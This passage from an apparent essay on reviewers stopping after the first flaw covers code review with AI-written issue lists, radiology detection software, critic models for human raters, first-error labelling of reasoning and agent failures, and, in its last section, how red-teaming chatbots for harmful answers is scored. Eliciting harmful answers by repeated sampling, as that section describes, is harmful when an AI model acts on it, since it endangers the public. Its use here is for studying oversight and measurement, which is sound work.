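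Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues avoided a full review. They relied on the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the programming library it was using. Others were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The interviews did not measure how many flaws any of these methods caught.

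These shortcuts would cause reviewers to miss flaws even if they hadn't already found one. For example, one developer looked over all the method signatures, the lines that give each function's name and inputs, and asked whether each function was needed. Someone reviewing the invoice change this way would see the name `getAllInvoices` but not the code inside the function, where the ownership check is missing. A plan that never mentioned ownership wouldn't help them notice the missing check either.

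The developers' habit of rereading everything after a fix could also affect the first reading. Someone who expects to reread all the code has less reason to finish reading it before sending the first comment. If they do reread it all, stopping early only postpones the search.

A short literature search in December 2026 found no study that isolates how finding one flaw affects people's search for others in AI output. The coding-agent experiment in which visible failures preceded silent ones planted at most one flaw in each solution. Reviewers in the advertisement study could mark several faulty scenes in the same video, but the study had no versions of the videos with the first fault removed for comparison.

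The aquarium task could be used for such a study. Researchers would prepare two records. In one, the agent invents the child's price and gets the family's residence wrong. In the other, it looks up the right price but makes the same mistake about residence. Each group of reviewers would see one record and list everything wrong with the answer instead of giving a verdict. Researchers would then compare how often each group reported the residence mistake. The two errors would have to be independent, so that correcting the price did not make the residence mistake easier or harder to see.

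## When a machine or a colleague supplies the first flaw

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to find the first flaw themselves. Many code reviewers now see one before they start looking, because a colleague has commented on the change or an AI tool has listed its problems. Someone who opens the invoice change might see a comment about the function name on line 8. If they miss the ownership check on line 41, the comment may have distracted them, or they may have assumed line 41 was fine because it had no comment.

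### Found flaws, shown flaws and unmarked lines

A reviewer who reads about a flaw in someone else's comment doesn't have to search for it, which may leave more attention for the rest of the code. But the reviewer may also jump straight to the bad name on line 8, whereas someone who finds it unaided has usually read at least the first eight lines. In both cases the flaw can take up attention, steer the reviewer towards similar flaws and provide grounds for sending the change back.

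Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including not looking where the machine flagged nothing. It can occur without a first flaw, so it can be tested separately from stopping after a first flaw, using a tool that reports no problems. If reviewers given such a report on the invoice change miss the ownership check more often than reviewers without a tool, an earlier flaw can't be the cause.

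Some trust in the tool is reasonable. Suppose one change in 100 lacks a needed ownership check, and the tool warns about 70% of these. When it gives no warning, the chance that the check is missing falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The reviewer then has less reason to look for a missing check, but people also tend to miss flaws they rarely see, and this one is now even rarer among the changes without a warning.

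In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) asked 47 untrained people in two experiments to look for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, a simulated detection system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes. When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than people who had no marks. When the marks helped people identify what they were looking at, the researchers found no benefit and no significant harm. In both experiments, people with marks examined less of the picture.

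In practice the two causes often occur together. An opinion article by Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, gives an illustrative case in which an AI tool and a radiologist both identify a suspicious mass in one breast. Satisfied, the radiologist stops looking and misses small calcifications in the other breast. The article calls this "satisfaction of report", but the radiologist's own find could have had the same result. The article also suggests, as a theoretical possibility, that AI could reduce satisfaction of search by prompting people to review the whole image.

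### Reviews that began with ChatGPT's list

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI-written list of issues affects code reviewers. They planted a total of 48 issues across the Java and Python versions of six small programs, including a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses. Most, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. Others were bugs, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

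The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions, by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. In the first condition, developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started with a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started with a list of exactly the planted issues, written by the researchers but presented as AI output.

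| | No list | ChatGPT's list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues on the list, average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed issues that developers kept, average | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
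| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviews that began with ChatGPT's list identified no more of the planted issues than reviews written from scratch, even though the list already included 42% of them on average. The researchers conclude that the list biased the developers, who added hardly any planted issues to it.

This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. If the developers had kept every correct comment and found half the issues ChatGPT missed, they would have found about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). That assumes people find the issues ChatGPT missed as easily as the ones it caught. At the other extreme, ChatGPT may have caught only issues the developers would have found anyway. The list would then add nothing, and they would score 50% even if they had searched just as carefully. The truth is probably in between. A more direct test would compare how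 often people found the issues missing from the list, with and without the list.

The sample is also small, and the researchers warn that it may have been too small. They estimate that ChatGPT's list had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from halving those odds to doubling them. If unaided reviewers find 50% of the planted issues, reviewers with the list could find anywhere from about 33% to 66%.

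### What the developers added

The developers removed nearly a fifth of ChatGPT's comments and added an average of 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 that unaided developers reported. Some of this difference was inevitable because the list already included issues they would otherwise have reported themselves. Those who started with the complete list added 5.6 issues, so seeing four genuine flaws did not make them stop looking.

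But the longer reviews were not better at catching serious problems. Two other experienced developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones people found unaided averaged 1.8, and the extra ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. In one comment, ChatGPT called a method's logic sound and suggested explaining it in the code. In its review of another program, it missed the faulty hexadecimal conversion.

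The comments also clustered on the lines that the list mentioned. Developers with ChatGPT's list commented on 371 different lines between them, 23% fewer than those without a list. The number of lines covered per review did not differ significantly, so developers with the list were more often commenting on the same lines as each other. Part of this overlap follows from the design. If two developers start with the same nine comments and each keeps seven, their reviews will overlap even if both read the rest of the program as carefully as they would have without the list.

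The list did not save time either. Developers with the complete list spent an average of 57 minutes in total, 17 reading and writing comments and 40 reading and running the code. Unaided developers spent 42 minutes, 12 on comments and 30 on the code. These differences were not statistically significant, but the averages give no sign that developers neglected the code to deal with the comments. Confidence barely changed, perhaps because a list of problems does not help anyone understand how a program works.

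In the experiment, ChatGPT happened to report no issues in the Python stopwatch program, which contained four planted ones. Too few developers reviewed that program to show whether seeing no reported issues made them less careful.

### Stronger models and what they leave out

GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues, but newer systems produce much better lists. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, five months earlier. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on code from a large company, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

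A reviewer who accepts such a list without adding anything may now catch more flaws than one who works alone. The remaining flaws are those that agents have difficulty finding, particularly in large changes and where the evidence is spread over several parts of a program. The missing ownership check could be one of these, because recognising it as a flaw requires knowing that no other part of the shop's program checks who owns the invoice.

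People can find some of the flaws that agents miss. Half of the bugs in the test were ones that human reviewers had caught before the change went into the project, and the best agent missed about a fifth of these. But Yang and colleagues tested the agents without people, so we can't tell from their results whether reviewers would still have caught those bugs if they had seen the agent's comments. They also summarise a study of 4,335 code changes in industry, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and changes took longer to close on average.

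### One comment from a colleague

A human comment had a more encouraging effect in an earlier experiment. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two short Java changes and find as many bugs as possible while spending as little time as possible. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type, and the others saw no comments.

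In the first change, the comment concerned a crash that occurs when another part of the program passes in an empty value. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the other part to prevent it. In the second, the comment concerned a corner case, an unusual input for which the code gave the wrong answer. The table shows how many developers found each of the remaining bugs:

| Change and remaining bug | With the comment | Without it |
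|---|---|---|
| First change, another empty-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, a wrong answer | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, an empty-value bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The only statistically significant difference is the large gain in the first row, where the comment reminded developers of a problem they would normally have ignored. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and do not distract reviewers from other types of bug, so projects have no reason to hide the comments.

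The second half of that conclusion is less secure. In both changes, fewer developers found the bug of the other type when they had seen the comment. The combined drop was about ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 29 to a gain of 10. The researchers argue that the effect would be trivial even if a larger sample made it significant. But in the first change, the share who missed the other bug rose from 18% to 33%, which would matter a lot if it were real. Some developers who had seen the corner-case comment also said that they concentrated on corner cases and didn't consider empty values, which resembles what psychologists call perceptual set.

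### A comment and a list are different kinds of help

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tufano and colleagues did not directly show that the list made people overlook unlisted issues, and Spadini and colleagues did not rule out that a comment has the same effect. Still, a long list from a machine could well do more harm than one comment from a colleague.

One reason is the length of ChatGPT's list. Nine comments can look like a finished review, whereas a single comment leaves most of the review to be done, and the developers who received the list were in effect editing a draft. They also had to check nine claims about the code, and while they were tracing one of them they were not looking for anything else.

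Whether the first flaw comes from a machine or a colleague may matter too. People may assume that a program has examined every line, whereas a colleague who left one comment may have looked at only one function. If so, they would treat the absence of further comments from a program as stronger evidence that the rest of the code is sound. But the developers in the 2024 experiment rejected some of ChatGPT's suggestions, so they did not trust it blindly.

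The type of flaw could be the most important difference. The comment that helped in 2020 was about a specific kind of bug that occurred again in the same change. Much of ChatGPT's list was about minor style and documentation issues, which may have prompted developers to look for more of the same. In the invoice change, a comment about a missing login check might remind the reviewer to ask who owns the invoice, but nine comments about names probably would not.

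These explanations are guesses, because the two experiments differed in length, source and type of flaw. Researchers could test them by attributing the same comments to either a colleague or an AI tool, and by varying the number of comments. They would plant one serious flaw that none of the comments mentions, then compare how often reviewers find it with and without the comments.

### Perfect prompts on chest X-rays

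Radiologists have more experience with machine-made lists than programmers do. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on an image. Early systems for mammograms marked so many harmless spots that radiologists in one study rejected 97.4% of the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009). This gives a radiologist good reason to doubt a mark, but no reason to suspect that the software missed a cancer, because software that marks almost anything suspicious seems unlikely to miss one. US regulators told radiologists not to disregard their own findings just because the software had not marked them.

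Such software might reduce subsequent search misses, because if it finds the nodule, the radiologist should have more time and attention for everything else. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) tested this with the method the Iowa group had introduced in 1990. Sixteen readers examined 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. A simulated detection system pointed to every added nodule and never raised a false alarm.

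The prompts helped readers report more nodules, 49 compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without prompts. But the nodules still interfered with the detection of other abnormalities. Accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.68 without a nodule to 0.65 with one, about the same drop as in the earlier experiments. Prompting therefore did not remove the problem, which suggests that the effort of finding the nodule was not the main cause.

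Readers also seemed more reluctant to report abnormalities than in the experiments without prompts, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less for anything the software did not mark, which would be automation bias on top of the usual subsequent misses. But the comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between them could also have contributed.

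Another experiment by the same group seems to contradict this one. In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (2013), Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues asked 15 radiologists in training to read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. This time the nodules were the lesions at risk of being missed, and the researchers added other abnormalities as the distraction. Prompts greatly improved nodule detection without making readers worse at finding the other abnormalities.

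The two experiments tested different things, though Adamo and colleagues cite them as conflicting evidence on whether detection software reduces subsequent misses. In 2007, the software marked the distracting lesion and the researchers measured what else readers missed. In 2013, it marked the lesion that readers were likely to miss, so it is not surprising that they found it more often. The 2013 readers also showed no subsequent search miss effect without the prompts, so the software had none to remove. Schartz and colleagues think this may be because the readers were already poor at finding nodules when nothing else was wrong. A tool that reliably finds missing ownership checks would help a code reviewer catch them, but one that reliably finds bad names might not.

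### Software that finds the second aneurysm

*Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists* (Pennig, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) shows that software can help by finding what people miss in brain scans. The study used scans from 104 patients with bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. The patients had 126 aneurysms in all, so 22 were in addition to a patient's first. Three radiologists read the scans without help, taking an average of 43 seconds each, and then saw the software's results and could amend their own.

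The most experienced radiologist missed 11 aneurysms, ten of them additional ones. The software found eight of the 11. The researchers put the misses down mainly to satisfaction of search. Separating the main aneurysms from the additional ones makes the pattern clearer:

| Reader | Main aneurysms missed, of 104 | Additional aneurysms missed, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 13 years' experience | 1 (1%) | 10 (45%) |
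| Radiologist with 4 years' experience | 4 (4%) | 13 (59%) |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 5 (5%) | 12 (55%) |
| Software | 15 (14%) | 3 (14%) |

The software missed the same share of main and additional aneurysms, so the additional ones were not harder for it to detect. This is some evidence that the radiologists missed them because they had already found another, although what is hard for software to detect may differ from what is hard for people. The study had no matched scans without the main aneurysm, so it could not test this explanation directly.

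The radiologists also had a good reason to search less after the first find. They knew that every scan contained at least one aneurysm, so they had to keep looking until they found one. They were also told to read thoroughly but quickly, as in an emergency. Only 18 of the 104 patients had anything left to find after the first aneurysm, so stopping there would have been the right decision for the other 86.

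After seeing the software's results, the radiologists added 34 aneurysms between them, all of which the software had marked. Of these, 30 were additional aneurysms. The software also marked 87 places with no aneurysm, fewer than one per scan. Three aneurysms were missed by all three radiologists and the software. Because the radiologists finished their own reading before they saw any marks, the study can't show whether marks would have made them search less.

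### Lesions without a mark

The best measure of automation bias in these studies would be how often readers find lesions that the software fails to mark, compared with and without its marks on screen. Reader studies often report only the detection rate for all lesions, which can rise even as readers get worse at finding unmarked ones.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 mammograms with cancer, and the software marks 80 of the cancers. Working alone, the radiologist finds 50 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20. With the software, the radiologist finds 60 of the marked cancers but only 6 of the unmarked ones. The share of all cancers found rises from 60% to 66%, while the share of unmarked cancers found falls from 50% to 30%.

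*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, found that with AI assistance the hit rate of junior trainees rose from 56.9% to 61.6%, and that of senior trainees from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants improved from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be chance. AI assistance seems useful for less experienced readers, but these figures don't show whether they detected more or fewer of the cancers that the AI did not mark.

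People can add to what software finds when they read the images first. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (2022), a study of chest X-rays, the software missed 13 of 65 lesions, and at least one doctor had found 12 of these. When the software marked lesions the doctors had missed, they accepted its help in 78 of 117 cases (67%). They accepted it less often for faint lesions (55%) than for distinct ones (74%), so reviewers may still miss the flaws that are hardest to see, even when software marks them correctly.

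Software can also lead people to abandon a correct answer by not marking anything. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) includes a case in which a physician found a lung cancer, then withdrew the finding after the software failed to mark it. One case can't show how often this happens. The error was not a subsequent search miss, because the physician had already seen the cancer.

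Eye tracking could show whether readers neglect unmarked areas before they reach that stage. A small pilot study from January 2026, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, compared how radiologists read chest X-rays with the software's marks shown or hidden. It detected changes in reading time, how long radiologists looked at lesions and how much of the lungs they covered. The researchers caution that responses to AI prompts differ between types of image. Lung coverage would be the most useful of these measures, especially if combined with the hit rate for unmarked lesions.

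### Critics for people who rate AI answers

AI developers have built similar tools, called critics, for the people who check model answers. A critic is a language model that lists problems in another model's work to help a human rater judge it. It matters whether raters find problems that aren't on the critic's list, because their judgements become training data.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with help from a critic model. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the critic, about as many as people found without help.

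These proportions suggest that for every ten flaws unaided raters found, assisted raters found about 15, roughly ten from the critic and five of their own. So assisted raters looked beyond the critic's list, but they reported only about half as many flaws of their own as unaided raters did. Part of this drop is overlap, as with the developers who used ChatGPT's list, because the critic had already listed flaws the raters would have found themselves.

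OpenAI later trained critic models to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that these critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. The people in these teams were therefore mainly useful for removing false alarms, though they may also have found new bugs that made up for real ones they wrongly removed from the critic's list.

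Both critics are far weaker than the models of 2026. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a more recent study from Google DeepMind, tested different ways of presenting AI help to people checking whether statements in AI answers were true. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered. Raters judged whether a statement was accurate and did not list flaws, so the result concerns automation bias, not missing further flaws after the first.

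In the 2026 study of AI-generated advertisements, reviewers marked far more scenes as faulty with the AI checkers' findings on screen than without them. The findings may have helped reviewers notice real faults, or persuaded them to accept doubtful ones. In either case, the higher count does not show that reviewers looked closely at the scenes the AI had passed.

When raters compare two answers, a flaw the critic leaves out can decide the result. In the earlier example, if the critic lists only the wrong date in the answer with the invented court case and the arithmetic slip in the other, the two answers look about equally flawed. A rater who checks both claims carefully but looks no further may choose the answer with the invented case.

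## Reviews that are designed or paid to end at the first flaw

Some reviews end at the first flaw because the form has room for only one, or because the reviewer earns nothing for finding a second. A rater who flags a wrong date and never gets to an invented court case may be doing what the developer asked. The record of such a review looks the same as one left by a reviewer whose attention failed.

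Changing the instructions can distinguish a reviewer who overlooked a flaw from one who stopped before reaching it. Suppose two reviewers of the invoice change both report the bad name but not the missing ownership check. One of them read line 41 and noticed nothing wrong. The other stopped at line 8 because the company wants reviewers to send changes back at the first objection. If the company starts asking for complete lists, the second reviewer may well catch the missing check, while the first will probably do no better than before.

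### When one flaw is enough

Stopping at the first flaw is sensible when the reviewer only has to accept or reject an item and nobody will reuse it if it's rejected. A company that has an agent write five versions of a function and keeps one can reject a version at its first serious flaw, because any other flaws in it will never reach a customer. Stopping does more harm when the agent repairs the rejected version or a model learns from the review, as with the invoice change and the invented court case. A developer estimating how safe a system is also needs more than one example, because one flaw shows only that the failure rate isn't zero.

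Finding one flaw may not be enough even to decide whether a piece of work fails. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts with doctoral-level training to grade 888 proofs written by AI models. The researchers rejected the common practice of labelling only the first error, because a proof often contains a small slip before the mistake that ruins it. One proof tried to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 5 mixes up a sign convention, which is easy to repair. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, which is fatal. A grader who stopped at step 5 would not know that the proof fails.

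The experts did not have to list anything after the first fatal error. That error is enough to reject a proof, since no later step can rescue it, but a repair has to fix any later errors too. The researchers also had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the results to their training data as correct examples. A proof repaired at step 9 could still fail at step 12, so it matters that strong models checked each repaired proof before it went into the data.

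A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong flaw. In the same study, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its score dropped to 55% when the researchers also considered whether it had found the same errors as the experts.

### How long to keep looking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses search theory from the 1940s to work out how long a person should check an AI draft. A draft contains a flaw with probability *q*, and never more than one. If there is a flaw, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

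*1 − e^(−V/κ)*

This is an exponential detection curve. If κ is 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the flaw within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each further five minutes of checking cuts the remaining chance of missing the flaw by 63%, so each adds less to the chance of finding it than the five minutes before.

Suppose a flaw takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it and causes 600 minutes of trouble if they don't, so a catch saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average, which it does while the chance of an undiscovered flaw is above κ/590, or 0.85%. A reviewer who sets the time in advance should therefore check for *κ × ln(q / 0.85%)* minutes, or not at all if *q* is below 0.85%.

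Lijo also considers a reviewer who stops as soon as they find a flaw. The table applies both rules to these costs:

| Drafts with a flaw | Minutes of checking, time set in advance | Drafts that keep a flaw | Longest search, stopping at a find | Drafts that keep a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 4.4 | 0.84% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 12.8 | 0.77% |
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 19.6 | 0.60% |

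When the review time is set in advance, the share of drafts that still have a flaw after review doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. A better AI saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the number of flaws customers see until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

This changes slightly when reviewers stop at the first flaw they find. A reviewer who keeps to a fixed time spends the last few minutes on every draft, even after finding the flaw, while one who stops at a find spends them only on drafts that may still contain one. Those minutes are more likely to turn up a flaw, so it makes sense to search a little longer before giving up. The effect is largest when flaws are common, which is why slightly more flaws get through under this rule when the AI is better.

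In this model, a draft never has more than one flaw, so stopping at the first is always right. That assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the formulas can't be used to calculate what a reviewer loses by stopping when a draft may contain several flaws.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. Claude checked short financial briefs against company filings, with at most one wrong figure planted in each brief. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. When Lijo told it that 30% of the briefs were wrong, it missed no errors. When he told it 3% instead, it made about seven fewer of the nine possible lookups and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs.

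The AI reviewer did not adjust its effort gradually, as the model predicts. In a separate test with true error rates, 96% of its reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. This suggests that the AI worked out whether a full check was worth the stated cost. People rarely have such costs written down. No draft contained a second flaw, so the experiment doesn't show what any reviewer does after finding a first one.

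### When a first flaw is a reason to continue

Because flaws in real work tend to cluster, a first flaw can be a warning about the rest of the draft.

Suppose that 80% of drafts are careful, with an average of 0.2 flaws, and 20% are careless, with an average of 3. Within each group, the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of no flaws is *e^(−λ)* and the chance of exactly one is *λe^(−λ)*. That gives:

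| | Careful drafts | Careless drafts | All drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flaw | 18% | 95% | 34% |
| At least two flaws | 2% | 80% | 17% |

A random draft has a 34% chance of containing a flaw. A draft that contains one has a 52% chance (0.174 divided by 0.335) of containing another. The second chance is higher because careless drafts make up more than half of the flawed drafts but only a fifth of all drafts.

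This reverses if the two groups are too similar. If careless drafts averaged only one flaw, a random draft would have a 27% chance of a flaw, and a draft known to have one would have a 25% chance of another. With these proportions, careless drafts need to average about 1.2 flaws, six times as many as careful ones, before a second flaw becomes more likely after the first is found than the first was. In general, this happens only when the chance of at least two flaws is greater than the square of the chance of at least one.

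The 52% applies to someone who knows only that the draft has a flaw somewhere, for instance because an automated test failed. A reviewer who finds a flaw while reading has learned more. Suppose flaws are equally likely anywhere in the draft, and the reviewer has read the first tenth without missing any. The chance of a flaw in the rest is 75% if they found at least one in that tenth and 29% if they found none.

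For this reader, finding one flaw is a sign that the draft has more whenever some drafts are worse than others. If all drafts are equally good, it doesn't change the chance of other flaws. It is reassuring only if one flaw makes others less likely, as with Lijo's drafts and the forest photographs, where an obvious face lowered the chance of a faint one from one in two to one in three.

Lijo's formula can roughly estimate how much longer a reviewer should keep checking after finding a flaw, if we treat the rest of the draft as a new one with at most one flaw. With the same costs as before, the reviewer should spend about 22 more minutes on the rest after finding a flaw in the first tenth, and about 18 after finding nothing. Finding a flaw adds only a few minutes to the ideal search, so the main loss comes from stopping at once and skipping all 22 minutes.

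In Lijo's model, underestimating how common flaws are also wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes flaws are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra missed flaws. A reviewer who believes flaws are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure whether a first flaw is the only one should therefore lean towards looking further.

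### Labels that end at the first wrong step

Some developers teach AI models to check reasoning with training data that stop at the first error. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels from people who marked steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the labels up to the first incorrect step in each solution to train a process reward model, which scores solutions step by step.

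They stopped labelling at the first mistake for two reasons. They wanted to compare this kind of training with the simpler method of marking a whole solution right or wrong, and labels on later mistakes would have given the step-by-step method an even bigger information advantage. They also wanted labelling to cost about the same for both methods. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so pointing to the first one takes little extra work.

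The step-by-step model trained on these shortened labels still picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions on recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers.

The same rule has shaped the tests for such models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions and asked models to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there was none. They wanted a simple test that suits many kinds of model, and they doubted that steps after an error can be clearly classed as right or wrong. If step 3 gives *x* as 2 when it should be 3, step 4 may apply correct algebra to the wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same reasoning to treat a solution as flawed from its first error onwards, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses *ProcessBench*.

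This argument covers only mistakes that follow from the first one. Suppose step 8 of the same solution uses the formula for a circle's area where it needs the surface area of a sphere. That is wrong whatever *x* is, but labels that end at step 3 leave it out. A model can still learn to recognize this mistake from other solutions where it comes first. But mistakes that usually come late in a solution will be scarce in the data, because labeling has often ended at an earlier one.

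Under this rule, overlooking an early flaw does more damage than overlooking a late one. If an annotator misses a mistake in step 3 and stops at one in step 8, they have labelled step 3 as correct, which trains the model to accept that mistake. Stopping at step 3 would only have left step 8 unlabelled.

Annotators disagree about where the first error is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether an AI-written solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. The sample was only 18 solutions. Some of the disagreement may come from missed flaws, and some from different definitions of a flaw. For example, *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, while Zheng and colleagues' test counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity.

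Newer models have made the rule harder to defend, because they often notice and correct their own mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, gave three process reward models solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and others with a mistake that was later corrected. The best model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%. Labels that end at the first error may be one cause of the gap, but a model could also have marked a solution down because it correctly noticed the early mistake.

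The researchers therefore labelled every step. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts again soundly counts as right. They compared a model trained on these labels with one trained on PRM800K. Of the steps that the PRM800K model marked as right, 36% were wrong, compared with 15% for the new model. The new model was also trained on long, self-correcting solutions like those in the test, so better labels may not explain the whole difference.

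Outside mathematics, later steps often make sense by themselves. *BioPRM* (2026), on biology laboratory procedures, allows for several wrong steps in a procedure and does not assume that an early error spoils the steps after it. If a procedure uses the wrong temperature in step 2 and the wrong chemical in step 6, a scientist needs to know about both.

### One step to blame for an agent's failure

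When an AI agent fails at a long task, developers often look for a single step that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduced the mistake responsible for the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), an AI judge picks one critical step without which the agent could have succeeded, and prefers the earliest when several candidates are similar. One label is enough if correcting that step would have made the task succeed.

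But failed runs usually contain more than one error. *TRAIL* (2025) counts 841 errors in 144 records of agents' work, almost six per record, though about 42% concern formatting or instructions that the agent did not follow. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises these annotations as inconsistent about where an error belongs, so the exact count is uncertain.

Correcting one of these errors may not save the task. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps how the errors in a failed run cause or worsen one another. The tool also rates each error as high, medium or low, according to whether correcting it alone would prevent the failure or make it much less serious. If no error gets a high rating, a developer who fixes only the first mistake should expect the agent to fail again. The researchers tested the tool on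 100 failed runs, using reference maps prepared by AI agents. Those maps agreed fairly well with a set prepared by human experts.

Some researchers now ask annotators to record every flaw. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators read each failed run from beginning to end and marked every step that contributed to the failure. If an agent repeated a search that had failed, they marked each repetition but not the first attempt, which had been reasonable.

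Listing every flaw doesn't have to make the verdict harsher. *Holistic Evaluation* recommends recording a small formatting slip, because it may be part of a pattern across many runs, but not lowering the score of a run that it didn't affect. Reviewers can then report everything they notice without worrying that a trivial comment will cause good work to fail.

### What a red-teamer gains by going on

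A red-teamer's first success often answers the question they were hired to answer. If a developer has decided not to release a chatbot that will explain how to make a poison, one such explanation is enough to hold back the release for now. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". Stopping at the first success becomes a problem when the developer repairs the reported weakness and releases the chatbot, or uses the number of successes to judge how safe it is.

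The usual measure is the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate is normally the share of goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be getting the chatbot to write instructions for a particular crime. Many studies count a goal as achieved if at least one attempt succeeds, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

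That number comes from a real comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers per request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single answer. The gap therefore doesn't show that the first method was better.

Scoring by goals also doesn't measure how many ways there are to reach each one. Suppose testers try to get two chatbots to do 100 forbidden things and succeed with 40 in each case, so both chatbots score 40%. Each of those 40 can be reached through only one weakness in the first chatbot, but through twenty in the second. If the developers fix exactly the weaknesses the testers reported, the first chatbot's score falls to zero on a retest, while the second's could still be 40%.

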